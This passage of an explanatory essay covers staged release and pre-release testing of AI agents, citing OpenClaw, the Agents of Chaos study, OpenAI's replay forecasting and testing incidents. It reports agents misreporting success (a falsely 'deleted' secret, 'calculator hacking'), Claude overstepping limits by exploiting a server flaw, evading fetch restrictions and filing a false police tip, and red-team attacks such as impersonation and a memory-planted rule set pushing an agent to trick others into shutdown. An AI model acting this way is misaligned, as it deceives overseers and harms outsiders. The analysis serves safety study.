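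The maintainers can also release new versions in stages. OpenClaw's *Release channels* describes a development version for people who want unfinished work, a beta version for testers, a stable version for most users, and a slower channel for those who prefer to stay on older versions. New versions usually go to beta testers first, but the maintainers can publish straight to the stable channel, which is useful for an urgent security fix but risky for a large new feature.

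The beta channel is a weak check on new versions because the maintainers learn of most failures only from complaints. If testers report 1% of serious failures, they would need to run 300,000 tasks without reporting one to bound the serious failure rate at one in a thousand tasks. OpenClaw has published a version about every two days, so finishing those tasks before the next version would take 15,000 testers each running ten tasks a day. If testers instead shared their logs and reviewers caught half of the serious failures, 300 testers would be enough.

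OpenClaw currently collects almost no data of this kind. According to OpenClaw's *Telemetry*, its skill marketplace, ClawHub, counts installations by logged-in users who have not turned counting off. Removing a skill does not lower the count, and ClawHub does not collect prompts or records of what an agent did. The maintainers could keep this default, which protects owners' privacy, and ask a few hundred willing testers to share redacted logs.

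Skills could also be released in stages. OpenClaw says ClawHub currently approves any skill that passes its scan automatically, making it available to everyone at once. Some malicious skills still got through, and ClawHub added screening by NVIDIA in June, according to Unit 42. Since late March, OpenClaw's default has also been to block add-ons from being installed when its own scan finds dangerous code or fails to finish, according to *npm openclaw 2026.3.31-beta.1*.

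ClawHub could go further and cap a new author's skill at 50 installations until a person has reviewed it. The thief in the earlier example spends $5,000 on a harmful skill and earns $50 from each installation, so under the cap he would make at most $2,500 and lose money. A thief who can cheaply produce hundreds of variants would be harder to deter, so the cap would have to apply to all of an author's skills combined, and ClawHub would need to make new accounts difficult to create.

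OpenClaw's staged releases do not bind people who copy its code. CoderClaw's *Development Channels* (2026) describes a renamed version of OpenClaw with its own stable, beta and development channels. If OpenClaw's maintainers hold a feature in beta, CoderClaw's maintainers can release it to everyone the same day. CoderClaw's maintainers can also remove restrictions that OpenClaw has added.

An open project can prevent this only by delaying publication of the risky part, as OpenAI did with the larger versions of GPT-2. The maintainers could develop a powerful new tool privately, test it with a small group and publish the code after it passes. They would lose the outside inspection that found so many of OpenClaw's flaws, unless they invited some of those inspectors into the group. Delaying works only before publication, so it doesn't help with anything OpenClaw can already do.

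### Objections to staged release

Early users differ from later ones. Anthropic's pilot favoured people without sensitive set-ups, but the public includes people who give an agent access to everything. Suppose an agent fails once in 10,000 tasks for careful users and once in 500 for careless ones. If 95% of the pilot's tasks come from careful users, the agent has a 56% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure. But if half of its tasks come from careless users after release, it will fail more than once in 1,000 tasks, a rate the gate was supposed to rule out.

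A developer can reduce this problem by choosing participants who resemble the next stage's users rather than the previous stage's, for example by drawing names at random from a waiting list, though people who join a waiting list are still keener than average. It can also require 3,000 clean tasks from each important group separately, but only for groups it has thought to distinguish. If the participants still turn out to be unrepresentative, a staged release at least means the group is small when the developer discovers the mistake.

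Some failures appear only at scale, like the theft in the earlier example, which is profitable only above 10,000 users. The size of the steps in a staged release determines how many people are exposed when such a failure first appears. If a developer starts with 300 users and multiplies them by ten at each step, it will have 30,000 when the thefts begin, compared with 19,200 if it doubles them. Doubling is safer but takes more than three times as many steps to reach the same number of users.

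A criminal who finds a weakness during a small pilot may also keep quiet until the final stage, when it is worth more. No gate can detect an attack that nobody has launched, so a developer needs to keep monitoring the agent, and keep the ability to stop it, after the release is complete.

Delaying release also has a downside. In June 2026, about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, but Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools for defending software. The rest had to wait, including hospitals and small software projects that criminals might attack in the meantime.

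In this case wider access would probably have helped less than it seems, because maintainers were already receiving reports of flaws faster than they could fix them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. A developer can also share a model's benefits without sharing the model, as Anthropic did when it searched open-source projects itself and sent the results to their maintainers. Fable 5 gave the public most of the new model's abilities while withholding the dangerous ones. Unlike a new feature, an urgent security fix should usually go to everybody at once, after the developer has tested it enough to be sure that it doesn't break the product.

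Early access can also favour the well connected. Mythos Preview's launch partners included some of the world's richest companies, and Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use. Competing banks might reasonably ask why JPMorganChase could repair its software first. Participants who depend on the developer for access may also hesitate to criticise it in public.

Anthropic's second group was broader and included organisations in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic said it chose them because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic, and for most of them could affect more than 100 million people. That criterion is defensible, but it favours large organisations, and Anthropic alone decided who met it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets early access. Testers would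 have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results, and the board could invite people the developer would not have considered. A board would need funding, technical knowledge and protection from lobbying, and it could slow a release. For a low-risk product, it would be simpler to fill some of the places in each stage by public lottery.

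## Controlled studies and simulated use

Even a staged release exposes its first users, and the people they deal with, to an agent whose faults are still unknown. Researchers can find some of those faults before release by inviting people to attack a few agents in a laboratory, replaying real conversations with a new model, or using a small test to forecast what will happen over a very large number of uses. Each method misses some kinds of failure, and some tests have also affected people who were not taking part.

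### Twenty researchers and six agents

The best-known small live study of OpenClaw is *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues. In February 2026 they ran six agents for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. Each agent had its own virtual machine, email account, memory files and access to the chat service Discord. Four agents used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, but other participants could also message it.

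The agents began by emailing members of the laboratory to introduce themselves. Participants could then try whatever they liked. The study had no comparison group, because Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures could happen, not to estimate how often they would.

Several agents gave private information to people who had no right to it. One agent refused to give the Social Security number in its fictional owner's email to a researcher it didn't know, but then forwarded the whole email, including the number. The same researcher complained to another agent about a lost message and said time was short. That agent sent a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine.

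In another attack, a participant changed their Discord display name to match the owner's. In their existing channel, the agent checked the account's permanent ID and refused. The participant then opened a new private channel, where the agent could not see the earlier conversation. There the agent accepted the display name as proof of identity and deleted its own memory and configuration files on request. Many of OpenClaw's chat channels had a similar weakness.

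In a slower attack, a participant persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and to save a link to it in its memory. The participant, who could still edit the document, then added invented holidays with special rules. One holiday required the agent to trick other agents into shutting down. The agent refused to observe the holidays about half the time, but the participant reworded the rules after each refusal until it complied. The agent also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

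Agents sometimes reported success when they had failed. A participant asked one agent to delete an email containing a secret, but it had no tool for deleting emails. With the participant's approval, it reset its entire email program and said the secret was gone. The agent's owner could no longer use the program but could still read the email on the provider's website. A study that relied on the agent's own report would have counted this as a success.

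The agents also resisted some attacks. One agent recognised malicious instructions hidden in an image and in encoded text, and rejected more than 14 variations of a trick using fake system commands. A participant also tried to get an agent to forge the sender of an email, but failed however they phrased the request.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that better engineering could fix only some of these failures, and they regard prompt injection as a structural feature of such agents. They also found that the agents had no reliable way to tell whom they were supposed to serve and tended to satisfy whoever was most insistent.

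### What the missing safeguards explain

Steinberger objected on OpenClaw's blog that the researchers had run the software "in sudo mode with disabled guardrails" and then presented the results as what ordinary users get. ("Sudo" gives a program an administrator's powers.) He added that the researchers had since acknowledged the disabled guardrails in the paper, but that the headlines had not changed.

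He is largely right about the set-up. Shapira and colleagues write that the agents had unrestricted command-line access, in some cases with administrator privileges, and no limits on their tools, "in contrast to the default settings". The researchers also ignored OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent. His complaint about sandboxing is weaker, because each agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, which protected the researchers' own computers but not the agent's mailbox or memory. As for the framing, the paper calls the system "homebrewed", but its abstract still refers to "realistic deployment settings".

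The dispute is easier to judge one failure at a time. The table gives a rough assessment of what each failure depended on.

| Failure | What made it possible | Safeguard most likely to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent resets its email program | Unrestricted commands | Owner's approval before risky commands |
| Agent forwards private email to a stranger | A stranger can give it orders | One trusted person per agent |
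| Agent obeys a false display name | A stranger can open a private chat | Approval of new senders by account ID |
| Agent follows the edited constitution | A stranger can get a link into its memory | One trusted person per agent, and treating outside documents as untrusted |

Restricting commands would clearly have prevented only the first of these failures. The others happened mainly because strangers could talk to the agent. The study is therefore weak evidence about a lone owner who follows the documentation, but fairly good evidence about an office or club that shares an agent. A lone owner's agent may still read emails from strangers, which could contain hidden instructions.

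A follow-up could settle much of the argument by testing each attack on agents with the default settings and on agents with the safeguards off. If an attack worked half the time without safeguards and a tenth of the time with them, twenty attempts on each setup would usually reveal the difference. Such a study would cost little and would measure how much the safeguards help, which neither the original study nor Steinberger's reply can do.

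A small study cannot show how common a failure is. Shapira and colleagues did not record every failed attack, and several participants tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The participants were also AI researchers with nothing to steal, so their attacks could not show what thieves would do once an agent became popular. The study also revealed little about what agents do unattended. The agents rarely took the initiative, even when told to act autonomously, and their scheduled tasks often failed until an OpenClaw upgrade on 10 February.

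### Replaying real conversations

People trying to break an agent use it differently from ordinary users, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI's researchers tried to avoid both problems by testing new models on conversations that people had already had with older ones.

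Researchers take a conversation with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut it off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about what a tool did, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. The share of replies with a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations to test the forecast.

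The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, all from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. To check whether the replays seemed real, the researchers had a model classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each set of conventional tests, 5.1% of the replays and 5.4% of the real conversations.

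The replays predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time when the rate of a fault rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts, covers fewer faults. In the 13 cases where the researchers could compare the two methods, the replays were right 12 times and the usual test seven times. Most of the replays' forecasts of the actual rate were within a factor of two to five.

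A simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replays beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories but were not more accurate overall. Among the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays did better in eight. So replays are most helpful when a new model behaves differently, which is when a developer most needs a warning. Williams and colleagues fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but they had updated their method after the model's release, so the forecasts were not made entirely in advance.

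The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The main cause was a difference between the replay software and the software that ran the real service. Without that difference, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. But the researchers learned how much it mattered by comparing their forecast with a real release.

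A retrospective audit of replays also detected calculator hacking, a fault that first appeared in GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have caught it before releasing that model. OpenAI reports that replays have already influenced its safeguards and release decisions.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because an agent's next step may depend on files or websites that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on the live versions could also cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools by supplying a plausible result whenever the agent ran a command or looked something up. The second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a collection of past tool results, and network services that it could read but not change.

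Researchers tested the simulation on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used Codex, its programming agent. A judge saw one real and one simulated ending to the same session and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. Without the extra information, it picked the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. A realistic result can still be wrong, but replaying the same model also produced misbehaviour at rates similar to those in the real sessions.

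Replays can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs in one conversation in ten million has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a million replays. Replays also use requests people made to an older model, so they may not include new uses that a more capable model makes possible, and they will not include thieves who adapt to the new model.

The method also requires conversations from an earlier release, and OpenClaw's maintainers have no central store of sessions to replay. A public collection could partly fill the gap. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a set of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. OpenClaw owners could volunteer their sessions for a similar collection, but they would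 have to remove other people's emails or get permission to share them.

### From a thousand tests to a million uses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same request, so a request that looks safe after one try might cause a failure on the thousandth. They therefore estimate each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it causes a given failure on a single try.

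Most requests are very unlikely to elicit a failure, but a few are much riskier, and a model that receives more requests is more likely to receive one of these. Jones and colleagues found that the risk of the worst request usually grows in a regular way as the number of requests increases, so they could measure the growth in a small test and extrapolate it to larger numbers of requests.

The table gives an invented example. The first two rows can be estimated from a test of 1,000 requests, because the test's tenth-riskiest request shows roughly how risky the worst request in a hundred is. The other rows are forecasts.

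| Number of requests | Chance that the worst one causes the failure on a single try |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 3 |

Each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the odds that the worst request fails lose half their zeros, going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, for example. In the test of 1,000 requests, even the worst one would probably not fail in a few tries. But a million requests are forecast to include one that fails about a third of the time.

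To calculate such a forecast, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let S be the share of requests that score above ψ. For the riskiest requests, ln S falls almost linearly as ψ rises, so ln S ≈ aψ + b. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n requests, they set S to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back into a probability.

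The researchers can calculate the probability of one exact reply without waiting for the model to produce it, which would take far too long if the chance were one in 100 million. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so they multiply the probabilities of the pieces that make up the reply. For failures that could take many forms, they generated 100 to 500 replies to each request and counted the failures, which is much slower.

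Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of as many as 90,000, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% were within that range. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

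The researchers also gave a model up to 100,000 different sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would gain power or avoid being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by about five percentage points on average. But a multiple-choice answer may not match what an agent would do with real tools.

A developer may care more about whether any failure will occur than about the worst request. Small risks across many requests can add up to a large one. The researchers forecast this overall risk for up to 500,000 requests. With 1,000 test requests, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. Such a forecast can help a developer decide what to investigate, but it is too rough to serve as a precise limit on harm.

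Researchers have since looked for better ways to measure very small probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches for rare outputs by adjusting its sampling within the model's activations, the numbers the model calculates as it processes text. More accurate estimates could serve as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

The researchers' experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. They expect the method to work at larger scales, but checking this would mean generating millions or billions of requests. They also assumed that the test requests and the later ones were of the same kind, which is hard to guarantee for an agent because its owner may install a new skill the next day. Researchers have to define a failure before they can measure its probability, so they cannot use the method to discover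 a kind of failure nobody has thought of.

Applying the method to agents would also take a long time. A laboratory that repeated each of 1,000 tasks 1,000 times would need a million runs, which would take almost three years at 1,000 runs a day. It could instead run each task 100 times and then repeat only the 50 riskiest another 1,000 times, which would take 150 days. But it could then miss tasks that fail less than once in a hundred runs.

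### When tests reach outsiders

Testing agents in a laboratory does not protect the public if the agents can use the real internet. The non-profit Sage runs AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents pursue goals using their own computers and email accounts. In December 2025, the agents' goal was to perform random acts of kindness. On Christmas Day, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 sent an unsolicited thank-you email to Rob Pike, one of the creators of the programming language Go. Pike was furious and said so publicly.

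Willison found in the project's logs that the agent had discovered Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of a GitHub commit. He objected that nobody had reviewed the emails before the agents sent them. The project's staff then changed the agents' instructions to forbid unsolicited email. A mail server that accepted only approved recipients would have been safer, because an agent may overlook an instruction.

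*Agents of Chaos* also affected people outside the study. One agent named six members of the laboratory, without their consent, in a public Moltbook post about its first week. Later, a researcher posing as its owner told it that a man was threatening the owner and asked it to spread the word. The agent emailed the accusation to its whole contact list and to others. The man was fictional, named after the villain of the Book of Esther, but the same attack could have used a real person's name.

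More serious cases came from companies' own tests. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and Anthropic then found similar cases in its cybersecurity tests. Axios reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more cases, some on websites run by American federal, state and local agencies. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee. In other cases it used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the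 earlier cybersecurity incidents.

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On a police website about unsolved murders in Philadelphia, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

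The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the model submitted it. The earlier comparison of a public release, a pilot and a laboratory was based on the assumption that the laboratory would notice every failure. This case shows that a company can run the test, keep the records and still take months to tell the people affected. The harm was small because of the website's spam filter, not Anthropic's own safeguards.

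The design of the test made such an accident fairly likely. If one web page in a thousand has a form that could mislead somebody, a model that carries out tasks on 10,000 random pages will encounter about ten. A reviewer could have foreseen this risk without knowing anything about Claude's tendencies. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*.

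Cutting off the internet makes tests less realistic, but researchers can observe many failures without a real victim. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a safety study of OpenClaw, used a working agent with real services but sent emails only to addresses the researchers controlled. Payments went through a test mode that moved no money, and the agent's file operations stayed in a workspace the researchers could restore from a backup. Testing Claude on a copy of the Philadelphia website would likewise have shown whether it would submit a false tip, and no tip would have reached the real site.

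Researchers who need live web pages could let a model read them but not submit anything. This would have prevented the false tip, but not necessarily the cases where Claude got around a token or a fee, because the unwanted action in those cases was reading the data.
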